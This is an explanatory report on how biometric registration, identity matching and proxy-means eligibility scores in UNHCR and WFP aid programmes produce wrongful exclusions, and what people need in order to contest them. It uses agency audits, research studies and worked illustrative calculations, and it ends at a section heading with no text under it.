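# Contesting automated eligibility decisions in humanitarian biometric registration systems

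## How aid registration works and what it takes to contest a decision

In humanitarian work, registration means recording a person or household in the database of an aid agency or a government. Most assistance depends on it, including food, cash and, for refugees, the document that proves who they are. Over the past twenty years, agencies have added biometrics to these databases, usually fingerprints, iris patterns or measurements of the face. Along with them, software has taken over part of the work of deciding who somebody is and what they should get.

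Some of those decisions are wrong. A family can lose its food aid because a scanner failed to read a thumbprint, a clerk recorded three children instead of four, or a formula ranked the household as less poor than it is. Citizens of a rich welfare state can usually appeal such a mistake and, if that fails, sue. People in refugee camps often have no papers, may not be able to read a notice, and deal with organisations that national courts generally have no power over.

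### Who registers people, and why

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers refugees and asylum-seekers. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, keeps its own register, SCOPE, of the people it feeds, many of whom never left their country. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in armed conflicts, registers people for relief and to trace missing relatives, and has published detailed guidance on handling their data. Host governments also run registers, and according to UNHCR's *Introduction to the guidance on registration*, they are taking over more of the work in every region. Where a government leads registration, its policy may determine whether a person can object to giving biometrics, according to a footnote in UNHCR's *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*.

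People register to obtain legal status as a refugee and to get services, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. *Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises* (Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia, 2021) describes people who register with UNHCR and do not understand why they don't automatically receive aid.

Agencies want to count people, plan supplies and stop anyone registering twice. UNHCR first used biometrics in 2002, on Afghans returning home from Pakistan, so that each family drew its cash grant only once, according to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*. A year later, UNHCR's handbook showed that it still expected to use biometrics sparingly, but by 2010 their use was official policy. The spread of cash aid encouraged wider use, since banks have to identify their customers under anti-money-laundering rules and donors want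 more assurance for cash than for flour. It is hard to say how much fraud biometrics prevent. One person whom Holloway and colleagues interviewed mentioned studies that found a saving of 20% of the value distributed, but those studies are unpublished and the researchers could not check them.

Registration fell in 2025. According to UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026), national authorities and UNHCR had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers across 105 countries, down from 91% the year before. UNHCR supported 1.9 million individual registrations in 88 countries, down from 2.7 million. A separate UNHCR (2025) figure, which includes partners' work, is more than 100,000 people registered a month across 159 countries. UNHCR processes biometric data in 79 country operations, though not every registration includes biometrics.

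According to its *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026), WFP reached 121 million people in 2025 and sent 86% of its cash-based aid, by value, through what it calls trusted digital systems. These systems are not necessarily biometric. Published totals for biometric records alone are older; Biometric Update's *UNHCR reaches 7.2M biometric records but critics express concern* dates from 2019.

Much of the fall is due to funding shortfalls, which cut UNHCR's registration capacity by almost half in 2025. UNHCR reports that it also became less able to confirm that the data it already held was accurate and up to date. Outdated records will presumably accumulate, with fewer staff to correct them.

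### One household, from arrival to food

When a couple with three children crosses a border and reaches a UNHCR registration site, the family will go through most of the following steps, though details differ between countries and agencies.

UNHCR's *Verification Exercise SOP template* (2018), a model procedure for re-checking a whole population's records, puts the duplicate check early. Staff search the biometric database before the interview and enrol people after it, and quality control and the ration card come last. Software automatically compares each person's biometrics with all those already stored, in UNHCR's global database if the site is online and in a local one if it is not. If the software finds an existing registration, staff take over, and UNHCR leaves the details to local procedures. Someone already registered in the same country gets counselling and no new registration. For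 someone registered elsewhere, staff contact the office in the earlier country and later transfer the case. The template's staffing list includes "litigation" and "escalation" staff, which suggests that the planners expected disputes during the exercise.

A match should count only as a suspicion until a person adjudicates it by comparing both records and deciding whether they belong to the same individual. That can take a long time. In an audit of its Yemen operation, WFP (2025) found that 55,035 biometric records in its Aden office, 5% of the total there, had been marked as duplicates and were still awaiting adjudication. Where WFP had compared biographic data (names and similar details) instead, it sent lists of possible duplicates to partner organisations to resolve. The auditors could not review how the partners had decided because there was no systematic record of their decisions. Anyone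 wrongly removed this way would have had little to contest. In Mali, a project that WFP lists under its work on artificial intelligence removed more than 6,400 records as duplicates and saved $430,000, about $67 a record, though this is a saving only to the extent that the records really were duplicates.

The interview involves almost no automation. An official records names, family relations and place of origin, and looks at whatever papers the family has. Families without papers can still register, according to Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*. The official also decides who belongs to the household, which affects the family's aid because UNHCR gives assistance by "Registration Group". This takes some judgement, since a "brother" may be a cousin, and in a polygamous family the husband is registered separately while each wife heads a group with her children.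 UNHCR requires interviewers to explain how people can see, update and change their data. Interviewers must also explain that a person may refuse biometrics on legitimate grounds specific to their situation, in which case staff may register them and find another way for them to get aid.

At enrolment, the next step, a clerk takes fingerprints, iris scans or a face image for storage, and the family receives identifying numbers and a card. Dust, glare or poor light can spoil the image, which can cause failed matches for years.

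After registration, officials who have never met the family work from the stored record, so a typing error can affect the household wherever it goes. People make such errors under pressure. In an audit of its Ethiopia operation, WFP (2025) found up to seven enumerators sharing one device in a day, and some enumerators using more than ten devices to process up to 12,000 records. Enumerators left most of the biographic fields empty in a questionnaire of over 90 fields. In the government-held part of Yemen, WFP found 28,679 people in its system with several identity numbers and 4,264 with none. Families also change, and a record stays correct only if somebody reports each birth and death and somebody else enters it.

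The next step is deciding who is eligible. When there is not enough aid for everyone, agencies select households, increasingly by an eligibility score, which is a number or category computed from household data. In Ethiopia, local officials chose many of the households themselves, often on a general impression of who was vulnerable, until WFP paused its aid there in June 2023 after allegations that people were diverting food. WFP then moved the choice to community workshops, which apply written criteria. Charities draw up the list, and WFP checks it with community representatives and door-to-door visits. If the households wrongly included or omitted exceed 15% of those on the list, WFP repeats the exercise. A list with 14% errors therefore passes, and each household wrongly left off it has to complain on its own.

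By the May 2025 audit, WFP was starting to rank households by vulnerability score rather than by how many criteria they met. A computer can do that arithmetic, but people still have to choose the questions, the weight of each answer and the cut-off.

The version of SCOPE that tracks food aid also calculates each household's ration from its registered size, the food basket and the number of days, according to WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025). Staff then approve the distribution list if there is enough food at the site. The designers had not properly allowed for programmes that cap the ration of very large households, and the auditors found entitlements that did not match the number of people. A large family's ration could therefore be wrong even if its record was correct. WFP's technology division has since built a feature to handle the caps.

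The last step is verification, when a scanner compares the person collecting aid with the one record they claim as theirs. According to Siad (2024), in *Challenges and risks associated with biometric-enabled cash assistance*, refugees in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma camps and the Kalobeyei settlement do this every month, and a card stops working after three missed distributions. Haroun, a mechanic, told Siad that he had missed a month's food money because the scanner had not detected his fingerprints, and that his wife scans hers when this happens. This is one man's account, but his workaround is available only to people with a second enrolled adult at home. Staff could in principle overrule the scanner, but Caribou warns that people working under pressure tend to trust the system over their own judgement. It presents this as a risk and has no measurements from distribution points.

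None of this is universal. The authorities in northern Yemen refused to allow biometric registration, and WFP worked there with biographic data.

### Three kinds of wrong decision

A decision can rest on an identity-matching error. In a false match, the system treats two different people as the same person, so a newcomer may be told that they have already registered. In a false non-match, it fails to match someone to their own record, which is what Haroun described. Both error rates vary with the equipment, the age of the stored image and the people being scanned.

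A different fault occurs when the system identifies the right person but their record is wrong. The record may omit a child or give the wrong age or nationality. For instance, the Kenyan state refuses national identity cards to some citizens because they appear in the refugee database, a problem Kenyans call double registration.

A score can give the wrong result even when every entry in the household's record is true, because the questions, weights or cut-off may not reflect how poor the household is. An exclusion error occurs when a household meets the programme's own criterion of need but gets no aid, and an inclusion error occurs when a household gets aid without meeting that criterion.

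Each fault needs different evidence. Someone with a wrong match has to prove their identity, which may take only a second scan, a card or a neighbour's word. Correcting a wrong record takes a birth certificate or a witness, and a clerk with permission to edit the file. Correcting the data does not fix a wrong score, so the family must either show its poverty directly, for example through a home visit, or dispute the formula, which requires knowing what is in it.

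Each of these faults leaves a household with less food or none, and so does a budget cut. In 2025 WFP's funding fell by almost 40%, and the agency lowered rations for eligible households in some places and left whole districts without aid in others. A mother who receives half of last month's ration cannot tell whether a child was dropped from her record or WFP ran short of money, and a review can help her only in the first case.

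### What contesting requires

A decision system is contestable if a person affected by a decision can dispute it and have it corrected when it is wrong. Contestability has five requirements.

1. The person learns of the decision. A household that never hears that it dropped off a list cannot object.
2. The person learns the reason, in enough detail to tell a failed scan from a low score.
3. The person can reach someone, through a complaint channel such as a help desk, a hotline or a community worker.
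4. Someone who is able to change the result reviews the decision.
5. The person receives the remedy: the food, the money or the document.

A system that meets only four of them still leaves the person where they started. A hotline operator who can only log a call satisfies the third but not the fourth, and a family whose case a reviewer agrees with still has no food until the aid arrives. This is also why a complaint differs from an appeal. People can complain about anything, from a rude guard to spoiled maize, but an appeal is a request to review a particular decision and change it.

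The agencies' own figures mostly concern the third requirement. WFP's *Global Assurance Project* (2025), a programme to tighten controls in its riskiest operations, reports that the share of country offices with a working community feedback channel rose from 32% to 83%, and the share with some means of checking for errors in eligibility rose from 45% to 75%. The offices supplied these numbers themselves, and a working channel may not lead to anyone who can restore a ration.

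UNHCR requires interviewers to explain how people can change their data. This helps someone whose record is wrong, but it gives no comparable help to someone whose record is correct but whose score was computed incorrectly by another agency.

### Legal status and legal standing

Legal status, which is permission to be in a country or recognition as its citizen, is different from legal standing, which is the capacity to bring a claim before a court or a similar body.

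Having status does not guarantee a hearing. People displaced inside their own country are usually its citizens and can in principle take their government to court. But if WFP dropped them from a food list, immunity protects it, because international organisations cannot be sued in national courts unless they agree to it. Immunity does not remove the claimants' standing, but it prevents them from getting a judgment. A recognised refugee may also have no law to rely on. Siad notes that data protection laws in the countries that host most displaced people are often weak or missing and rarely cover refugees, and Caribou adds that UN agencies are exempt from most such rules.

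Other people have no status at all. UNHCR estimates in its *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) that 4.5 million people were stateless, or not recognised as citizens by any country, at the end of 2025. It considers the true number much higher because many stateless people appear in no register. UNHCR also reports that at least three-quarters of refugees and asylum-seekers held legally recognised identity documents in 72 of 92 reporting countries in 2025. In the other 20, more than a quarter did not. Without documents, a person may be unable to file a case, or may be afraid to enter a courthouse where an official could ask about their right to be in the country.

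If a government keeps the register, a judge can at least summon it as a defendant, provided the person can get before one. If a UN agency refuses a stateless person, that person's only recourse in most countries is the agency's own complaint channel.

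## Errors in biometric matching at enrolment and at distribution points

The duplicate check at registration and verification at the distribution point use the same matching technique and are prone to the same errors. A strict match threshold makes it less likely that new applicants will be wrongly flagged as duplicates at registration, but if the same threshold is used at distribution, they can be refused food because the system fails to recognise them.

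### How software compares two scans

A scanner or camera takes an image, and software reduces it to a template, a compact set of measurements. For a fingerprint, these are mainly the positions and directions of the points where ridges end or fork. For an iris, they form a digital code that describes its texture. A blurred image produces a template with missing or false details, and no later step can recover the missing ones.

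Software compares two templates by computing a similarity score. Two scans of one finger never give identical templates, because pressure, skin dryness and finger angle vary, and different people sometimes have similar templates. Some scores for the same person are therefore lower than some scores for different people, so someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that the software will report as a match. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of that choice.

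| Threshold | False matches per million comparisons of different people | False non-matches per 1,000 comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 12 |
| 60 | 1 | 30 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 70 |

Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Reducing both at once requires better images, better software, or scans of more fingers and eyes per person.

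In a duplicate check at registration, a false match leads staff to suspect an honest newcomer of registering twice, while a false non-match lets someone claim twice at the agency's expense. In verification at a distribution point, a false non-match denies an honest person their ration, and a false match lets an impostor collect someone else's. A high match threshold therefore protects honest people from wrongful suspicion at registration but makes them more likely to be refused at distribution. An agency can set a different threshold for each check.

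Some people never receive a match score because the scanner cannot capture a usable image from them. Others have no template because they refuse to enrol, which raises a different kind of dispute.

### The duplicate check in a large database

Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and N the number of people already stored. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that a new person gets a false flag is therefore

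1 − (1 − f)^N

For example, if f = 1 in 10 million and N = 800,000, then (1 − f)^N is about 0.92, so the newcomer has about an 8% chance of matching a stranger. These values don't describe any particular agency's system. The next table uses other values.

| People stored (N) | Chance of a false flag if f = 1 in 10 million | Chance of a false flag if f = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
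| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 800,000 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 4 million | 33% | 0.4% |

A system that works well in a pilot can thus do badly after a national rollout, even with the same software and threshold. If the illustrative database grew from nothing to 800,000 people, the system would wrongly flag about 31,000 of them, three-quarters during the second half of that growth. UNHCR passed that size long ago. Biometric Update's *UN biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia* reports 8.5 million registrations, covering 80% of registered refugees over the age of five. Against 8.5 million records, even a false match rate of 1 in a billion would flag about 0.8% of honest newcomers.

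How far a clerk should trust a flag depends on the false match rate, f. Suppose that 1 newcomer in 100 has registered before and that the software catches all of these. Among 10,000 newcomers to the database of 800,000, there are 100 true duplicates and about 760 honest people with a false match, so nearly nine flags in ten are wrong. If f were a hundred times lower, there would be about 8 false flags to 100 true ones. The flag looks the same to the clerk in both cases, so an agency that doesn't know its false match rate cannot tell its staff how suspicious to be.

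The formula is also inexact for real databases, because comparisons are not fully independent and f varies from person to person. Faint or blurred templates tend to resemble other faint or blurred ones. For faces, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced false matches ten to a hundred times more often for some groups than for others, with West and East Africans among the worst affected. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps, and newer software may do better, but a vendor's average false-match rate could badly understate the risk in a camp in Chad.

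Aid agencies mostly lack the data they would need on matching errors. The Engine Room and Oxfam's *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (2018), which Oxfam commissioned to decide whether to end its moratorium on biometrics, reported that nobody had published a quantitative study of false matches in humanitarian systems. Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016) summarises work by Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, who has studied UNHCR's use of iris scans, and repeats a calculation that a 3% error rate would give 60,000 false matches among two million refugees. The 3% must be a rate per person, because at 3% per comparison about 99% of newcomers would falsely match someone by the time the database held 150 people. The review uses the figure to show the effect of database size, but it shows only that a small percentage of a large population can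 be many people.

Agencies can reduce f by comparing more body features. UNHCR's Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), introduced from 2015, records ten fingerprints, two irises and a face. The Engine Room and Oxfam agree that error rates fall as the amount and variety of biometric data increase, but they note that this also creates a larger store of sensitive data that people can never change.

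*Biometric Identity Management System* (2016), a set of slides by Accenture, which worked on the system, reports a four-week pilot in which 140 staff enrolled 16,849 refugees. The software flagged 314 suspected duplicates for adjudication, or 1.9% of the people enrolled, and 91% of these cases concerned children under four. Scanners got no fingerprints from 96% of children that age and no iris image from 86%, so the software presumably had little more than a face to compare, and 42% of the young children's face images were poor. The percentages imply that about 1,000 of the people enrolled were under four, and that roughly a quarter of them were sent for adjudication, compared with about one in 550 of everybody else.

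This is a contractor's account of its own product, and Accenture does not say how many of the 314 were true duplicates. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) later reviewed BIMS at headquarters and in five field locations. Its report, *Internal audit in the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2017), found that the system was fully operational and promised real benefits, but that UNHCR needed to give country operations more guidance and benchmarks for using it and to write operational guidelines on protecting personal data.

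### Answering a false flag

A flagged person can show that the software is wrong only if someone can examine the records behind the match. In BIMS each image belongs to a record, so an adjudicator can open both records and compare photographs, names, ages and relatives, or ask for a scan of another finger or the other eye. If the stored record shows a 60-year-old man and the newcomer is a nine-year-old girl, the adjudicator can reject the match in a minute. Two young men from the same district with similar names are harder to tell apart.

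Refugees can offer little evidence against a false match. Those who fled without papers may have no trusted document to disprove it, as the Chicago Policy Review points out. Refugees also have not seen the other record, so they cannot say that it describes someone else. Their best evidence might be proof that they were somewhere else when the other person enrolled, but they would need staff to tell them the date and place of that enrolment.

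A duplicate flag can also arrive late. When a site that has been working offline synchronises, the central server searches the global records and sends suspected duplicates back for adjudication. By then a family may already hold a ration card, and it loses aid it was already getting. The adjudication queue may be long, as WFP's auditors found in Aden, and an error is even harder to undo if it has passed into a government's database by then.

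### Afghan returnees and the anonymous iris scans

When UNHCR first used biometrics, on Afghans returning from Pakistan, a person with a false match had no way to prove the error. According to UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2002), each returnee received $5 to $30 for transport, and families got a household kit and WFP wheat. Dawn's *UN conducts eye tests to keep track of refugees* puts the food at 150kg for a family of five, enough to tempt some very poor Afghans to make the journey again for a second package.

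UNHCR began testing iris scans in Peshawar in the autumn of 2002, for everyone over twelve and later for everyone over six. The returnee sat in front of a camera, and software turned the image into a code and searched for it among the codes of all earlier returnees. If the code was new, the software stored it and the person could collect the package. If it was already there, the screen showed an alarm and the customer number from the earlier enrolment, and staff refused assistance. IT World Canada, a trade publication, timed the whole process at 20 seconds.

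UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2003), a press briefing issued a year into the programme, reported that the agency had checked some 202,000 people and found about 1,000 who had tried to claim twice. It said the equipment had "performed flawlessly" in the heat and dust of the border.

When an Afghan returnee's iris matched one already stored, UNHCR could not tell a false match from a second claim, because it had protected privacy by linking the iris codes to no name, age or destination. Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021) explain in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* that a returnee who matched by mistake could not prove that the stored iris belonged to someone else, and that no member of staff could overturn the result. Steinacker had run registration and biometrics at UNHCR for several years. The two writers say that this flaw came to light only fifteen years after the system started, and that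 the database grew to well over four million images. They name no Afghan who lost a grant this way, but the system's records would not have revealed such a case.

UNHCR's figures set an upper limit on the error rate. As a database grows from zero to N people, the expected number of false flags is about f × N² / 2, where f is the false match rate per comparison. Registering 202,000 people involved about 20 billion comparisons, so even if all 1,000 refusals had been mistakes, f would have been about 1 in 20 million. At that rate, a newcomer checked against four million images would have an 18% chance of a false flag. The true rate was probably far lower, perhaps low enough for nearly all 1,000 to have been cheating, but the published count is also consistent with every refusal having been a mistake.

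Jacobsen's *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology* describes the programme as an experiment on refugees, who had to take part to get any help, and notes that UNHCR itself called it "experimental iris testing". Jacobsen's earlier article, *Making design safe for citizens* (2010), places it in a longer history of testing technologies on foreign bodies before more valued citizens use them. The criticism is fair, but it is too generous in one respect, because a competent experimenter records failures and UNHCR had built a system in which it could not see the most important ones.

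Jacobsen and Steinacker add that UNHCR never used the design elsewhere. Its current system links each image to a person, so staff can check a doubtful match. This makes it possible to contest a flag, but it also lets anyone who seizes the database identify the people in it. Jacobsen and Steinacker wrote in August 2021, as the Taliban took over biometric devices the US military had left behind.

Some large exclusions that writers blame on biometric failure look different in contemporary accounts. The Chicago Policy Review says that 6,500 refugees in Mauritania lost assistance in 2013 because of a problem with the biometric system. Hersh (2013), an advocate for Refugees International, reports in *Malian Refugees in a Desperate State After UN Halts Services* that UNHCR confiscated 6,500 ration cards in Mbera camp after recounting the camp's population, on the grounds that the holders had registered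 more than once or had left. UNHCR's own report for that year mentions a joint biometric registration with the Mauritanian authorities and a stricter verification process. UNHCR therefore withdrew the cards because it judged the holders to be duplicates or absent, which may have been right or wrong in each case, and there is no sign of a technical breakdown. The number of people affected is uncertain because one card can cover a household.

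After thousands of people were removed from the list at once, some refugees responded by storming the warehouses and taking 15 tons of food and supplies. UNHCR then suspended its work in the middle of the September distribution, and 15,000 refugees missed their rations, far more than the number of confiscated cards.

### Verification on distribution day

Verification involves one comparison, so the size of the database does not matter and false matches are a small worry. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an impostor using a stranger's card will fail 999 times in 1,000. The threshold can therefore be set low, and false non-matches remain the important error.

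Most of this matching uses fingerprints. According to WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021), the agency had used 3.2 million cards for its electronic vouchers. Of these, 58.4% relied on a fingerprint, 32.5% on a PIN, and the rest on an iris scan, a code printed on the card or a photograph. The Engine Room and Oxfam name fingerprinting as the method with the highest error rate.

Manual work wears down fingerprint ridges, burns can remove them, and they lose definition with age. GroundUp's *How can I get my ID if my fingerprints aren't scanning properly?*, which concerns South African government ID, calls unreadable prints a common problem with older people. Ageing also changes irises in ways that can impede a match. A person who has lost a hand or an eye, or whose hands shake, may be unable to give the sample that a particular device requires. Dust on the scanner glass or sunlight in the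 lens can also interfere with a scan.

In the Accenture pilot, 12% of people aged four and over had only low-quality fingerprints and 1% had none that the scanner could capture, while 98% had at least one good iris image. One person in five had to repeat some of the fingerprints. After the pilot, 98% of fingerprints in a sample of 76,000 enrolled people met the quality standard. Most of the poor ones came from index fingers and thumbs, which are also the fingers a clerk would ordinarily ask for. These figures measure image quality at enrolment, not failure rates on distribution day, when the person may be years older and others are waiting in the queue.

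A lost connection can stop people from collecting aid even when their fingerprints and irises are readable. *The biometric assemblage* (Madianou, 2019) describes how Bassam, a Syrian refugee, shops at a grocery store in Jordan. A text message tells him that his aid is ready, he looks into an iris scanner at the till, UNHCR's database confirms his identity, and WFP pays the merchant electronically. If any of these steps fails, he gets no groceries and cannot know which organisation to complain to. Agencies can avoid part of the problem by comparing the scan with a template stored on a card or device, which needs no connection to a central database, though people can lose cards.

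### Why the same people fail again

A monthly failure rate does not show whether the same people fail each time, so an agency may mistake a problem concentrated in a small group for one that everyone shares. Suppose that 50,000 people collect food each month and 2% of them, or 1,000, fail the fingerprint scan. If failures were random, about 10,800 people would fail at least once during a year, and only about three would fail four times or more. If instead the scanner could never read the fingerprints of 1,000 people, those 1,000 would fail every month and nobody else would fail.

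Real failures must lie between these extremes, but most of the causes persist from month to month. A bricklayer's fingertips are still worn four weeks later. A poor enrolment image also stays on file, so enrolling again can help when rescanning the same finger does not. In the Kenyan camps where a card stops working after three missed distributions, a person whose scans fail every month could be off the list by the fourth month. Counting failures per person rather than per scan would reveal the problem, and it would take almost no extra work where the agency already logs each scan.

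### What staff do when the scan fails

The simplest fallback when a fingerprint scan fails is to try again. GroundUp advises cleaning the scanner, restarting the computer and trying several more times, then taking the prints in ink and scanning the paper, and finally using the iris or face instead. This is reasonable in an office with one applicant, but less so at a food distribution with a thousand people waiting, where someone has to decide how many attempts each person gets.

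Some fallbacks are official policy. In the Afghan programme, UNHCR exempted people with physical impediments and children too young for the equipment. A third of WFP's cards use a PIN, so a large agency can deliver aid without a biometric check, although people can forget a PIN or be pressured into handing it over. Haroun's workaround was to have his wife's fingers scanned, which would not help a widow living alone with small children or an old man whose family is dead.

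Staff can also override the result. WFP's auditors found that users of SCOPE could change or switch off its built-in controls when these conflicted with a programme's needs. The auditors considered this a weakness and wanted extra monitoring wherever it happened. Their concern was reasonable, because an official who can hand out food without a scan can also give it to relatives or sell it. But a person whose burned fingers cannot be matched depends on that official's discretion. If clerks risk suspicion for each override but nothing for each refusal, refusals will probably be more common than overrides.

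### What agencies gain from biometrics

The agencies have good reasons for using biometrics, and some of the benefits go to refugees, who often lose their documents or never had any. In SecureIDNews' *UN biometric system streamlines relief to refugees*, the UNHCR official in charge of deployment argues that a central biometric record lets the agency recognise such people throughout their displacement, with no card for them to lose. This is a serious advantage for people without papers.

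Jordan provides the best evidence of convenience. Refugees there used to wait months for a government identity card before they could open a bank account. According to the Engine Room and Oxfam, UNHCR cut this wait drastically by sending biometric data directly to the bank that paid out the cash. Biometric Update's *UN using IrisGuard iris recognition devices to aid Syrian refugees* quotes a UNHCR official saying that refugees can withdraw money when they choose, at any bank with a scanner, and that the agency needs no staff for warehouses or transport. By January 2016, 630,000 Syrians had registered for the scheme, and the Chicago Policy Review, which is generally critical of biometrics, reported no major problems with it.

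The anti-fraud case for iris checks is harder to assess. UNHCR told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, in August 2003 that the checks in Pakistan were already saving the UN millions of dollars. Refusing about 1,000 claimants at $30 each would have saved only $30,000, plus perhaps 30kg of food per person and some household goods. Most of any saving must therefore have come from deterrence or cheaper screening.

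Deterrence is a plausible reason that the iris checks rejected a smaller share of people. In 2002, when nearly two million people returned, UNHCR used the older methods and rejected more than 20,000 families for trying to go through a second time. If families averaged five people, that is about 5% of returnees, ten times the rate under the iris checks. Word had probably spread that the camera would catch repeat claimants. The older methods may also have turned away many honest families, in which case the iris scanner was an improvement for them too.

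Biometric checks at distribution points do not prevent theft earlier in the supply chain. People whom the Engine Room and Oxfam interviewed thought that the largest losses occurred there, before aid reached anybody, and that it was unfair to put the burden of checks on recipients. The researchers added that this was interviewees' opinion and that good evidence was lacking on every side. When NBC reported allegations that UNHCR workers had taken bribes, the agency replied that biometrics made identity theft "virtually impossible", according to Biometric Update's *Fraud accusations at UN refugee agency highlight importance of biometric systems*. Preventing identity theft would not stop an official from demanding money to process a genuine case. OIOS (2026), auditing 2022 to 2024, found that UNHCR worked in places highly susceptible to fraud and still had no coordinated approach to it.

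The case for biometric verification is stronger in WFP's newer system. After food was diverted in Ethiopia, WFP extended SCOPE to track food from the warehouse to the household and to verify recipients biometrically at handover. This makes it harder for a dishonest warehouse manager to report deliveries to people who never came, so the scan protects recipients from those who handle their food. By June 2025, WFP had completed the rollout only in Ethiopia and was introducing the system in seventeen other countries. Its auditors noted that WFP had not yet defined how to reconcile food stocks with what each household received, and the protection depends largely on that step.

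### Ration shops in Jharkhand

The best measurement of how stricter identity checks harm honest people comes from a state welfare scheme in Jharkhand, eastern India, rather than from humanitarian aid. Households with ration cards buy heavily subsidised grain from licensed shops, and the state began to require a fingerprint match with Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the reforms using a large randomised experiment and natural experiments, which compare people before and after changes that the researchers did not control. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

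The economists' 2020 working paper separates two stages. The state first introduced fingerprint checks, in an order that the researchers randomised across an area with 15.1 million beneficiaries. The checks alone did not reduce leakage, meaning the grain that disappears between the state and the household. They made collection slightly more costly for the average beneficiary, and people who had not registered an identity number beforehand received 10% less. The state later used the records of authenticated sales to decide how much grain to send out. Leakage then dropped sharply, but households also received significantly less. The figure of two million should therefore not be read as a count of failed fingerprints.

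Jean Drèze, an economist who has long studied India's food programmes, and several co-authors objected to how the three economists had presented this. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, sets out their complaint that public summaries implied the study had experimental evidence that fingerprint checks cut leakage, when it had none. They are right about the design. The randomised stage showed no reduction, and leakage fell in the later stage, which had no randomised control group. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation, and the study still provides some evidence that corruption fell, but that evidence is weaker than the evidence on who lost out when the checks were introduced.

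The percentages would not apply to a refugee camp. A camp usually registers and enrols people together, so fewer of them would lack a linked identity, but those who fail the match may have no other source of food. The second stage is a more useful warning. Once an agency plans deliveries from records of successful scans, a person whom the scanner rejected in March appears not to have needed food that month, and the agency may send less in April.

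## How eligibility scores are computed and where they go wrong

A person whose fingerprints match every month can still lose aid because of an eligibility score. Agencies use these scores because they cannot afford to measure poverty directly, which would mean interviewing hundreds of thousands of families every year about their spending on food, rent and medicine. Instead, agencies interview a sample of families and use the answers to predict every other household's spending from proxies such as its size or the type of house it lives in. Economists call this a proxy means test. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests in their welfare programmes.

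### How a record becomes a score

UNHCR and WFP have scored Syrian refugees in Lebanon this way since 2016. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 model, which was used to allocate more than $380 million of aid a year. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for UNHCR in Lebanon, so it is partly an insider's account, though unusually detailed.

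In April and May 2018, interviewers recorded the spending of 4,364 refugee households. Half of them spent less than about $87 per person per month. The researchers linked each household to its entry in UNHCR's registration database and looked for the traits that best predicted spending. The formula has this form:

log(monthly spending per person) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a household trait in the record, such as the number of people, the share of them under five, whether anyone has a disability, or the district where they live. Each b is a weight estimated from the survey, and a negative weight means that households with the trait tend to spend less. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of spending, a weight of −0.10 lowers predicted spending by roughly 10%. The researchers estimated the weights with the lasso, a form of regression that gives a weight of zero to any trait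 that adds little to the prediction, so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the sample.

The agencies then apply the same weights to every registered household, most of which were not surveyed. Households near the bottom of the predicted ranking had 5.5 members on average, and 10% of those members were men aged 18 to 50. Households near the top had about two members on average, and 46% of those members were men in that age group. Large families with few working-age men therefore tend to get aid, and single men tend not to.

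Most proxy means tests also use possessions. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) pools the traits from formulas that countries have used, which cover demographics, education, assets, work, location and the surrounding community. The study leaves out total income and measures of hunger, the most direct signs of need, because staff cannot easily verify them. UNHCR's model in Lebanon uses only data already in the registration database. Agencies therefore don't have to visit every family, but a typing error at registration carries directly into the decision about money.

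The 2018 study classed a household as needy if it spent less than $87 per person a month, the Lebanese government's estimate of bare subsistence. In practice, the budget set the cut-off. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) explains that the agencies started with the households with the lowest predicted spending in each district and worked upwards until the district's quota ran out. They did this once a year, so a family with a wrong score in August could face twelve months without aid.

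### One family and one wrong entry

Take the couple with three children who registered at the border. The weights here are invented, and a real formula has many more of them:

log(spending per person) = 4.80 − 0.10 × (number of people) − 0.15 (if a woman heads the household) − 0.20 (if a member has a disability) + 0.60 × (share of members who are men aged 18 to 50) + 0.10 (if the family lives in the capital)

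| What the record contains | Calculation | Predicted spending per person | Result at a cut-off of $87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: two parents, three children, rural district | 4.80 − 0.50 + 0.12 = 4.42 | $83 | Aid |
| One child missing | 4.80 − 0.40 + 0.15 = 4.55 | $95 | No aid |
| Old address in the capital | 4.80 − 0.50 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 4.52 | $92 | No aid |

The missing child raises the prediction in two ways, because the household has one fewer member and the father makes up a quarter of it instead of a fifth.

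Other mistakes do no harm until the budget shrinks. Suppose the father has left for Europe and nobody has updated the file. The correct prediction for the mother and three children is $70 (4.80 − 0.40 − 0.15 = 4.25), but the outdated record gives $83. Both are under the $87 cut-off, so she gets her money and has no reason to complain. If a funding cut lowers the cut-off to $75, she loses the money because of an entry that may have been wrong for years.

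Blank fields also affect the score. The Lebanese database had no education level for 12% of people, and the researchers treated missing answers as a separate category so that every household could receive a score.

### Counting the errors

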